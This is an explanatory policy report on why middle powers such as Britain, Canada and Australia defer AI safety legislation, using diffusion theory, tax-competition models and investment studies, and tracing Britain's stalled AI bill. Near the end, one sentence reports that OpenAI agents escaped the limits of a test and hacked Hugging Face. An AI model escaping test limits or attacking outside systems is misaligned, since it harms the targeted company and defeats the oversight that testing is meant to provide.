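# Why middle powers defer AI safety legislation to match larger jurisdictions

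## Middle powers, deferral and the ways rules spread

AI safety legislation here means binding law on the severe risks of advanced AI, with duties to test models, report incidents or halt a release. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2022 several mid-sized countries have drafted or promised such laws and then held back. Britain's government never introduced the bill it had promised, Canada's bill lapsed with the parliamentary session in January 2025, and Australia dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails. Ministers have often said that their country could not act before the United States or the European Union did.

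Deferral means postponing, dropping or suspending an AI safety law, or its penalties, in order to see or match what a larger jurisdiction does. The larger jurisdictions are the United States, the European Union and China, whose rules other states may copy or wait for. Deferral is hard to identify mainly because it is defined by motive. Laws are delayed for many reasons, and a government that is waiting for the United States can look much like one that has run out of time or never wanted the law.

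### Who counts as a middle power

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the term "middle power" to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century diplomat who put a middle class of states between the great and the small, and then to Australian and Canadian diplomats who wanted a role for their countries in the new United Nations. He finds no consensus today on a definition, thresholds or a list of middle powers. Most of the G20 apart from the United States and China could qualify in principle, though India expects to be a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging" power, and France and the United Kingdom, once great powers, might resent the label. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite. According to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026), the speech turned a descriptive label into a political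 doctrine.

The dispute over the label "middle power" is partly about whether it describes a state's position or its conduct. IEEE (2026), the Spanish defence ministry's institute for strategic studies, treats this tension as central. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister whom Patrick discusses, expects a middle power to have a record of creative leadership as well as diplomatic capacity. Higgott (2026) thinks the picture of middle powers as good international citizens was always overstated, and that today's middle powers hedge between the major powers issue by issue.

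Evans's kind of definition would be a poor choice for studying deferral, because a country that waited for others to write the rules would stop counting as a middle power. This report therefore defines middle powers by position, as states other than the United States and China that have real economic and diplomatic weight but cannot set world rules alone. The EU as a bloc counts as a larger jurisdiction.

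*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) also defines middle powers by their position, but a different one. Its "AI middle-power" is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some say over how companies deploy models. The paper uses the threshold in a Californian statute, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France and Canada are the boundary cases because they have companies that train general-purpose models (Mistral and Cohere), but both companies fall below the threshold on estimates from July 2026. The definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which a test of economic advancement would exclude, as well as the EU itself, so the paper's totals describe a somewhat different group of jurisdictions.

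### Why a middle power mostly regulates imports

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which limits what a law elsewhere can do. A developer sets a model's capabilities during training, and every product that uses the model has them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever the model is available.

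They write that a middle power must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". That seems a little strong, since any state can set conditions on what companies sell within its borders and tax the sales. But a middle power cannot control the training run, and the developer may prefer to leave a mid-sized market rather than comply. Its AI safety legislation therefore works largely as a rule on imports. The heaviest sanction is to keep the model out, which deprives the country's own firms and citizens of it. If the developer complies and makes the model safer, users in every other country benefit without their governments having to act.

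A government can pass laws on privacy, copyright and online harm while it defers AI safety legislation. Britain has its Online Safety Act of 2023, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts. These laws bind foreign companies too, but they regulate conduct towards local users, which a platform can change in one country without changing it elsewhere. A count of "AI laws" that combines all these laws with AI safety legislation will therefore miss deferral almost completely. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, the duties that exist fall mainly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms already under a supervisor, and seldom on the company that builds the model.

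### The forms of deferral

A government may never introduce a bill, as in Britain, or let one lapse, as in Canada. It may replace proposed duties with voluntary codes or guidance, as Australia did. It may also enact a law but suspend the penalties, as South Korea did with its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 with a grace period on fines.

Forms of deferral differ in how much law they leave on the books. A minister can end a grace period with little formal procedure, so companies have some reason to prepare. A lapsed bill has to start again from its first reading, probably under another government. Voluntary arrangements are harder to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and such testing can build the expertise that a later law would need or be used to argue that no law is needed.

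Countries also combine these forms. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the government had tabled a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

### How to tell deferral from ordinary delay

Ministers' statements are the easiest evidence to collect. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that on 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed its own law. That is a reason for deferral, but EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he also said that day that the country relies on sector-by-sector oversight. If that oversight were enough, a new law would be unnecessary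 whatever other countries did, so this is a rival reason for not passing one. Stated reasons are worth recording, but they are weak evidence on their own.

Timing is better evidence, provided the delay follows a foreign event. Law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (March 2025) reported that the British bill, once due by the end of 2024, would not appear before the summer, if at all. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* discussed the delay alongside a speech in Paris that February in which the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, attacked "excessive regulation". The sequence fits deferral, though imperfectly. The bill had already missed its first date when Vance spoke, so his speech cannot explain that delay, though the American election of November 2024 might.

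Draft legislation is a third kind of evidence. A government that means to match a foreign law will write for compatibility, by borrowing definitions or accepting compliance abroad as compliance at home. Numerical thresholds are the clearest sign. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a tenth of California's threshold, and a drafter who picks one of those figures shows which law they are copying. This test is probably the hardest to fake, but it can't be applied where no text exists, as in the purest instances of deferral.

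Against all this stand the domestic explanations, and each makes a prediction of its own:

- If Parliament lacked time, other bills of similar size should have slipped too. A government that found room for a long law on online harm has some explaining to do.
- If domestic lobbying did it, the retreat should follow what companies at home asked for, whatever happened abroad. This one is hard to isolate, because the companies with most to say about a frontier law are often foreign developers with investments to offer.
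- If ministers believe that existing law suffices, they should stop promising a bill, and should be able to name a regulator with power over the model itself.

Indecision can also delay legislation. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports conflicting accounts from two Labour sources. One said there were no firm proposals yet. The other said that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive for AI work. Only the second account describes deferral. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) still found the government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. These causes can operate together, because a foreign reason to wait is convenient for a cabinet that cannot agree.

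### Four channels of policy diffusion

Deferral would be an instance of what political scientists call policy diffusion, the process by which one government's choice of policy changes the choices of others. In the standard account, *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) tried to explain why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread so fast in the 1980s and 1990s. Their null hypothesis is that governments decide independently. Similar choices made at the same time are not enough to reject it, because a common shock also produces them. Every government faced the same chatbots in 2022 and 2023, so many would have started drafting rules then even if they had ignored what other governments were doing.

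They describe four channels, which apply as well to a decision to hold back as to a decision to adopt.

**Competition.** Governments may prefer strict rules but keep them only as long as rival countries do. Once one country loosens its rules, for whatever reason, the others fear losing investment and jobs, and follow. The underlying worry is regulatory arbitrage, in which businesses move an activity to the place where the rules on it are lightest. This can happen even if investors are wrong to believe that the laxer rules are better for them. Simmons and colleagues use the example of bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors better legal redress. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their closest competitors for trade and investment had done so. The theory makes three demanding assumptions: the policy affects where business goes, its effects arrive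 soon enough for politicians to care, and governments know who their competitors are.

**Learning.** Another country's law produces evidence. Suppose a ministry thinks it an even bet that a testing duty would drive developers away. It also thinks that, if the duty is harmful, there is a 30% chance that developers would stay anyway in the first country to try it, and if the duty is harmless, a 90% chance. The first country legislates and the developers stay. By Bayes' rule the probability that the duty is harmful falls from 50% to

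0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why waiting can be rational. The option value of waiting is the gain from putting off a costly decision until more is known, and here it exists only if another government goes first. Even then, governments may not learn the truth. In the study of public-sector downsizing that Simmons and colleagues summarise, rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped growth but heavily discounted evidence that a larger public sector helped it.

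**Emulation.** Governments also adopt policies because respected countries have them, even without much evidence that they work. Many states ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Adopting an AI law with no inspectors or fines would likewise copy other countries' rules with little practical effect.

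**Coercion.** A powerful state, or an institution under its influence, changes a weaker state's incentives, as the International Monetary Fund does when it attaches policy conditions to a loan. Simmons and colleagues say that proving coercion requires an identifiable coercer, evidence that it wanted the policy, and a channel through which it applied pressure. They also cite a scholar of IMF lending who argues that governments often accept loans because they want outsiders to impose the conditions. Similarly, a minister who blames Washington for a bill's failure may have wanted the bill to fail. *Policy Diffusion*, a later review of this literature, separates coercion from the other channels because coercion relies on enforcement, while the others depend on governments responding to one another.

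The channels differ in which countries a government watches. Competition is mainly between equals, so it would lead Canada to watch Britain and Australia, its rivals for the same data centres and laboratories, and to care less about what much larger jurisdictions do. A middle power that says it is waiting for the United States or the EU is describing something closer to learning or coercion. One study in the same collection found an exception. After the American tax reform of 1986, the countries that followed most closely were those with similar market institutions. Duane Swank attributed this to competition for investment with the United States, the dominant host and supplier of capital. American capital also dominates AI, so competition with the United States may matter more for AI legislation than competition between middle powers.

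### The Brussels effect

EU rules often spread abroad without a decision by any other government. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named this phenomenon, and *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) distinguishes two forms. The effect is de facto when companies that must obey EU rules in Europe choose to follow them everywhere, because following one set of rules costs less than following several. It is de jure when foreign governments write EU-style rules into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for it, and sometimes because the EU text gives smaller administrations a detailed template.

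Bradford sets five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the regulatory capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Production must also be non-divisible, meaning that a company finds it cheaper or safer to keep one standard worldwide than to make a different version for laxer markets. Where all five conditions hold, she expects the stricter regulator to prevail, the reverse of a race to the bottom.

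Whether these conditions hold for AI is unsettled. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) assessed the two forms of the effect separately for different parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Later debate has centred on the fifth condition. Schwab and colleagues report one view on which AI compliance divides easily, because the developer can keep the model the same everywhere while giving full documentation to Europeans and thin disclosures to everyone else. On the opposing view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much and the code becomes the worldwide baseline. Both views could be right about different duties, since a developer can much more easily confine a published risk assessment to Europe than training that makes a model refuse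 to help with a weapon.

### What each outcome would look like in the data

Convergence means that rules grow more similar across countries. If someone scored the strictness of every country's AI safety legislation each year, convergence would appear as a shrinking spread of scores, and it could happen at a strict level or a lax one. A race to the bottom requires countries to keep weakening their rules as they compete for businesses that can relocate. Free-riding means enjoying the safety that other countries' rules produce without sharing the burden.

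| Outcome | Average strictness | Spread between countries | Further sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence upward | Rises | Shrinks | Later laws reuse the terms and thresholds of stricter ones |
| Convergence downward | Falls | Shrinks | In a race to the bottom, each cut follows a cut by a commercial rival |
| Divergence | May go either way | Grows | Countries keep separate definitions, and developers sell different versions |
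| Free-riding | Rises in some countries, stays low in others | Grows | Foreign safeguards reach users in the lax countries, whose governments spend little on testing |

Simmons and colleagues track convergence with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This coefficient can change even when the gaps between countries do not. Suppose three countries have scores of 2, 4 and 6. The mean is 4, the standard deviation about 1.63 and the coefficient 0.41. If each country then adds four points, the gaps stay the same but the coefficient halves to 0.20, which looks like convergence. If all three instead weaken their rules by the same amount, the coefficient rises, which looks like divergence. For laws that start from almost nothing, it is safer to look at the standard deviation and the mean separately.

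A race to the bottom is also hard to detect among countries that have no AI safety law to weaken. It would leave hardly any trace in the statute book, because its effects would be bills that were never introduced or that ended up weaker than their drafts. The record therefore has to include drafts and withdrawals. Schwab and colleagues partly address this by coding a confirmed absence as a finding, because otherwise a government that considered a duty and declined it looks the same as one that never considered it. The reforms that Simmons and colleagues studied spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few hesitant adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off. A few years of data from the flat beginning of such a curve would look just like a lasting refusal.

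Free-riding is the easiest outcome to confuse with the others, because on paper it is simply divergence. It differs in how a country responds to stricter rules abroad. Under competition, learning or emulation, those rules make stricter rules at home more likely, or at least easier. A free-rider, by contrast, has less reason to legislate when foreign law builds more protection into the models the country imports. The de facto Brussels effect would make this possible by delivering EU safeguards to countries that never passed them. To detect free-riding, a researcher would have to look beyond the statutes to what developers release in each market, and to whether ministers cite foreign safeguards as a reason for having none of their own.

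## Competition for AI investment

Competition, the first of the four channels, gives a government a reason to defer legislation whenever it believes that AI companies would respond by investing elsewhere, whether or not that belief is correct. An investment has a named company, a sum of money and a site in somebody's constituency, whereas the benefit of a safety law is harder to see because it consists of preventing accidents, quite possibly in other countries. A minister who legislates and then loses a data centre will probably be blamed even if the real obstacle was the electricity grid. Companies know this, and since threatening to leave costs much less than leaving, they have good reason to overstate how easily they could move.

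California heard this argument in 2024, when its legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), from the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, publicised a forecast by the consultancy Encina Advisors that substantial parts of the state's AI industries would close or move out. The governor vetoed the bill, so the forecast was never tested. A year later he signed a lighter frontier law, SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) still described the state as home to many of the most powerful AI companies in January 2026, though the law had taken effect only days before. California also has a much stronger hold on the industry than most middle powers do.

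### A model of undercutting

The classic account of why small countries give way to competition comes from the economics of tax. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries that share a border and tax the same good. The countries are equally long, but the small one is less densely populated, and *s* is its population divided by the large one's. Everybody buys one unit of the good, at home or just across the border, and travelling costs *d* per unit of distance. Each government chooses the tax that raises the most revenue given the other's tax. If the taxes differ, the share of people in the higher-tax country who cross the border to shop is the tax difference divided by *d*.

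Suppose *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, set the large country's population at 1, and let both governments charge a tax of 0.7. If the small country cuts its tax by 0.01, it loses 0.001 on its own residents and collects almost 0.007 from the 1% of the large country's people who now shop there. If the large country makes the same cut, it loses 0.01 at home and gains less than 0.001 from abroad. The small country therefore has a much stronger reason to cut its tax than the large one.

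The small country's best reply to a tax *T* next door is (*ds* + *T*)/2, provided *T* is not too low, and the large country's best reply to a lower tax *t* is (*d* + *t*)/2. Solving the two together gives the equilibrium:

- small country: *t* = *d*(1 + 2*s*)/3 = 0.4
- large country: *T* = *d*(2 + *s*)/3 = 0.7

At these rates 30% of the large country's people shop abroad. The small country collects 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.16, which is 1.6 per resident, and the large country collects 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 per resident. With equal populations both would charge 1 and collect 1 per head. A small country thus benefits from competition, which affects what it will agree to. If the two countries harmonised at 0.7, the small country's revenue would fall from 1.6 per head to 0.7. With a minimum tax of 0.5, the small country would charge 0.5 and the large one would respond with 0.75, and revenue per head would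 rise to 1.75 in the small country and 0.56 in the large one. Kanbur and Keen showed more generally that the small country loses from harmonisation at any rate between the two equilibrium taxes, while both countries gain from a minimum anywhere in that range.

The model is about shoppers, but *Limits to Competition* (Agrawal, 2023) notes that later work extended it to any tax base that can move at some cost, including profits and capital. Some evidence supports the prediction about size. Using data on 27 EU members from 1981 to 2005, *Country Size and Corporate Tax Rate* found that larger countries set higher corporate taxes than their smaller competitors for foreign investment. The paper attributes this to companies' willingness to pay more for access to a large market, which is a different mechanism from easy border crossings.

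The result also depends on production costs being the same in both countries. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, drops that assumption. If production costs are sufficiently higher in the small country, its residents shop in the large one despite the higher tax there. If they are sufficiently lower, the small country can charge the higher tax and still attract shoppers from the large one, and harmonisation at a high enough rate then raises its revenue. This matters for AI because electricity, land and capital costs vary widely from place to place, and a country with expensive power may gain little from being lenient.

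### From taxes to safety rules

Some of this applies to AI. Companies can move part of their AI work at a cost, and if lax rules do attract foreign developers, a middle power with few of its own gives up little by adopting them. The harder a business is to move, the stricter both countries can be without driving it away.

Unlike a tax, a safety rule raises no money from the companies that stay. It lowers the risk of harm, but much of that harm would fall on people in other countries, so a government that counts only domestic benefits has even less reason to keep a strict rule than a revenue-maximising government has to keep a high tax. Companies also can't escape some safety rules by moving. A shopper who crosses the border avoids the home tax, but a developer that moved its offices from London to Dublin would still have to meet a British safety duty for any model it offered in Britain, if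 Parliament made the duty a condition of sale. The tax model depends on the obligation disappearing when the tax base moves, which doesn't happen with rules of this kind.

The model also appears to predict the wrong behaviour. In it, the small country undercuts the large one, whereas a government that defers says it will match. Undercutting and matching are hard to tell apart at present because the United States has no binding federal law on frontier safety to undercut, although a country could still offer subsidies. The difference would become visible if Congress passed one of the bills now before it. A government competing for investment would respond with something weaker, as in the model, where a rise in the large country's tax from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the small country's best reply from 0.4 to only 0.5. A government that was merely waiting would pass something similar to the American law.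 The EU already has a law, and measured against it, Britain and Australia look more like undercutters.

### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. They included testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In August 2025 the government was still preparing to regulate, possibly through a dedicated AI Act that would ban the riskiest uses, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

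Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on making the AI guardrails mandatory until the government had finished reviewing where existing law falls short. The recommendation appeared in its interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the Commission for reforms to raise productivity, which had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any other decade for 60 years. The Commission argued that poorly designed regulation could stifle the adoption and development of AI. It wanted the reviews to assess how much risk AI adds to the status quo in each use. It supported new AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where the government could neither adapt existing frameworks nor write a rule that applies to any technology.

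The argument for reviewing AI use by use is reasonable for consumer credit or medical devices, where a regulator already knows the use. It fits frontier models poorly, because such a review has no obvious place for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon. In its draft recommendations on AI, the Commission advises ministers to wait for Australian reviews and doesn't mention waiting for Washington or Brussels, so it wasn't recommending deferral in the strict sense.

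The Australian government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and dropped the guardrails. *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, from the privacy association IAPP, noted the plan's heavy emphasis on investment after a more safety-oriented strategy. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, from the law firm MinterEllison, described the light-touch stance as "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation" and confirmed that there would be no standalone AI Act. For safety, the government relied mainly on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute to monitor and test models. It kept to this position until November 2026.

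Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that the government had halted the guardrails, as business wanted, and had gone some way towards meeting the unions' demand to put workers at the centre of AI's introduction. The media union had earlier doubted, in MEAA's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), that higher productivity still raises wages. Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group that wanted separate AI legislation, said in its *Media Release* (2025) that the national AI plan "folds to Big Tech". Legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision on guardrails a major reversal.

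It is unclear how much foreign competition drove the decision. The government retreated as business had asked, which fits the domestic-lobbying explanation, and Tim Ayres had by then replaced Husic in the portfolio. The Plan's pitch to investors is consistent with competition, and Canada's government had also turned from safety towards growth earlier in 2025. But a government that accepted the Commission's view of existing law would have made the same decision without considering competition from other countries.

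### Where the A$116 billion came from

The most widely quoted figure from the Productivity Commission's interim report was its estimate that AI would likely add A$116 billion to the Australian economy over the next decade. The Commission started with published estimates that AI would raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by between 0.5% and 13% over ten years. After examining the assumptions behind these estimates, it judged that a gain above 2.3% was likely, with considerable uncertainty, and converted this to a rise of about 4.3% in labour productivity.

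Labour productivity rises by 4.3%, more than the 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity, because better technology makes it worthwhile for companies to install more capital. In a textbook growth model, the long-run gain in labour productivity is the multifactor gain divided by labour's share of national income. Here that implies a share of about 53% (2.3 ÷ 4.3), which is plausible for Australia. GDP is roughly A$2.7 trillion a year, and 4.3% of that is A$116 billion. If this reconstruction is right, the A$116 billion is the extra output in a single year once the gain has fully arrived, and it depends almost entirely on the choice of 2.3%. Scaled in proportion, the lowest published estimate would give about A$25 billion and the highest about A$656 billion. UTS's *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics,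 is among those who expect much less.

A larger problem is that A$116 billion is an estimate of the total gain from AI, and the guardrails would have cost only the part of that gain they prevented. If they had reduced it by 1%, the cost would have been A$1.2 billion a year, to be weighed against the harm avoided. If they had made hospitals and banks more willing to trust the technology, they might have increased the gain. The estimate is consistent with either outcome. It also isn't a measure of the investment Australia could attract, since most of the gain would come from Australian companies using AI, wherever it was built.

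### What decides where the money goes

"AI investment" covers businesses with very different reasons for being where they are.

| Investment | What mainly decides its location | How a duty on frontier models would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Power, grid connection, land, planning permission, distance to users | Barely, unless the duty covers computing providers or training on the site |
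| Research laboratory | Researchers, visas, universities, access to computing | If the duty attaches to development work done in the country |
| Start-up | Where the founders live, venture capital, first customers | Mostly through the price and availability of the models it buys |

Data centres are the largest AI investments and the ones ministers most like to announce. Investors put more than A$10 billion into Australian data centres in 2024, according to *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails* (Bawden, 2025). Husic made his proposal in September of that year, and companies must have committed much of the money earlier. Australia could therefore attract data centres while its government was discussing regulation, but the discussion may still have affected how much was invested.

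A limited supply of capital heavily constrains start-ups. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than a billion dollars, and the EU has had 11. A country with less venture capital depends on foreign investors, so it has reason to worry about anything that deters them, including regulation.

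Total AI investment is a poor guide to whether rules affect it, because a few deals dominate the total. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. IT infrastructure appeared to receive 65% of Europe's AI venture capital in 2025, but a single investor-country entry accounted for most of that, and the share fell to 28% when only EU members were counted. One company's decision could give a middle power a record year or a terrible one, and the government would be tempted to credit or blame whatever law was under discussion.

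### Venture capital after the GDPR

The best-known evidence that technology rules deter investment concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares funding deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. Its difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in America after that date from the change in Europe, which removes the effect of trends common to both. European ventures made 17.6% fewer deals a week than the American trend implied, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. Companies up to three years old were especially affected. The study counts Britain among the regulated countries because the GDPR still applied there.

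Four months is a short time to judge a law, but the version published in 2021 covered January 2014 to April 2019. It found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in Europe relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results. The drop was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data, as expected if the GDPR was the cause. The drop was also larger in the first six months than in the next six.

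These percentages measure the gap between two places, which can exaggerate what one of them lost. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals and the law moves five of Europe's to America. Europe then has 95 deals to America's 105, a shortfall of about 10%, although Europe lost only 5% of its deals. An American boom unrelated to privacy would also look like a European loss.

The follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues breaks the decline down by where investors are based. In its June 2025 version, deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals alongside European investors, who usually led. A later revision, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a third comparison, between industries that handle a lot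 of personal data and industries that don't. This removes much of the distortion from an American boom, because a general boom should lift both kinds of industry. In the revised estimate, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms in Europe's data-heavy industries. This finding is narrower than the claim that regulation cuts investment by a quarter, and I think it is more believable.

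This result is the most worrying in the literature for a middle power that depends on American capital. It also shows that a rule that covers every company selling in a market can still hurt local ones, because a young European company usually finds its first customers in Europe. But the GDPR applied to almost every business that handled personal data, while a law on frontier models with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or even the EU's 10²⁵, would exempt nearly all start-ups.

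The paper attributes much of the effect to uncertainty: investors didn't know which products complied, and large platforms announced their own policies only around the date the law took effect. This is also an argument against delay, because a government that promises a bill every year and never publishes one creates similar uncertainty without the protection a law would provide.

### Patents, research spending and the AI Act

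Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, judged EU rules much more favourably, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They found no absolute fall in European patenting after the GDPR, the Green Deal or the AI Act. After the GDPR, privacy-technology patents grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. But among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a common sign of quality, growth was 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States.

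They also estimated why the EU spends a smaller share of GDP on research and development than the United States. Regulation accounted for 1.7% of the gap, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51%, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. However, their measure of regulation is an OECD index of product-market rules, which are very different from a law on AI models.

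The paper offers weaker evidence on the AI Act than its headline suggests. It compares AI patents in 2016–20 with those in 2021 alone, the year the European Commission proposed the Act and three years before the EU adopted it. EU patents in core AI grew by 97.9%, compared with 78.6% for American ones, but the Act had not yet imposed any duties. The paper's statistical test also does not rule out harm from the GDPR. The test compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries, and found the EU's share of privacy patents 4.6 percentage points lower than the mix implied, with a p-value of 0.25. Because the test ranked the EU against only eleven other countries, the lowest possible p-value was 1/12, or about 0.08, so the result could not have reached the usual 5% level whatever the law's effect.

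The venture-capital and patent studies are compatible, since a law can reduce the number of young companies that get funding while established ones keep patenting. In the patent data, American residents contributed between 7% and 12% of the inventive work on AI patents filed by EU applicants from 2018 to 2022, while EU residents contributed only 3% to 4% on those filed by American applicants. Tomić and Dragičević treat this as a flow of talent towards Europe. But the inventors lived in the United States, so European companies may instead have put laboratories there to hire them.

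### Whether a frontier duty reaches a data centre

Suppose Australia required developers to test frontier models before offering them to Australians and to report serious incidents. These requirements would apply to any developer that wanted Australian customers, whether its servers were in Sydney or Singapore, so moving the servers would not reduce its obligations. The data centre's owner is often a different company, which may rent the same machines to a bank, a university and several AI companies.

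How much a safety law deters AI investment depends on how it is drafted. A duty triggered by training a model on national territory would give a developer a reason to train elsewhere, and training is easier to relocate than a service that needs to be near its users. A law could also require computing providers to identify their customers or report large training runs, which would affect data centres directly. A government can more easily enforce an order to halt a model when the machines are within reach of its courts, so a company might keep its most valuable models out of the country. A middle power that wants both a safety law and data centres can avoid most of these problems by attaching the law's duties to the sale of the model. Similar problems are harder to avoid in regulating bank lending, because lending moves across borders far more easily than data centres do.

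Even then, a company can make a data centre conditional on the government dropping a law that would never have applied to the data centre. This threat works only if the company is willing to give up a site it would otherwise choose. Its bargaining position weakens after construction, because its money is then tied up in a building it cannot move. Companies therefore have a reason to seek assurances early, and governments have a reason to avoid raising legislation until construction is under way. With a new project always under negotiation, there may never seem to be a good time to raise it.

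## Fear of losing access to foreign models and of trade retaliation

A company that dislikes a law can also stop selling to the country that passed it. Middle powers import almost all their frontier models, so their ministers have to consider whether a safety law would leave local hospitals, banks and armed forces with older models than other countries have, and whether the American government would retaliate with trade measures on its companies' behalf. Both worries appear in the history of Britain's AI bill.

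### The British bill, 2024 to 2026

Labour came to power in July 2024, having promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The planned bill was modest. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed with several governments in November 2023 to submit frontier models for safety tests before deployment, and the bill would have made that agreement binding, according to TechRepublic. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would introduce the legislation within a year.

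When ministers postponed Britain's AI bill in February 2025, City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* said they were hesitant to discourage investment, particularly from American technology companies. A week earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. Computing attributed repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. This is good evidence of deferral, but it is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because Computing and TechRepublic both relied on anonymous Labour figures who had spoken to *The Guardian*. The government still officially promised a consultation "in due course".

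The next postponement had more to do with copyright. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a larger bill covering both safety and copyright, which delayed it until the next parliamentary session at the earliest. Ministers had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Newspapers and musicians campaigned against this, and the House of Lords held up a separate data bill for weeks by repeatedly voting for rules on disclosing training material. After that, even a narrow AI bill was likely to attract amendments on copyright. This domestic reason for delay would have applied whoever had won the American election.

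Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, abolished the technology department. That September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that parts of the department still had not been reassigned. Meanwhile, pressure to legislate was growing. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the incident in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law does not target the people who create and shape AI systems.

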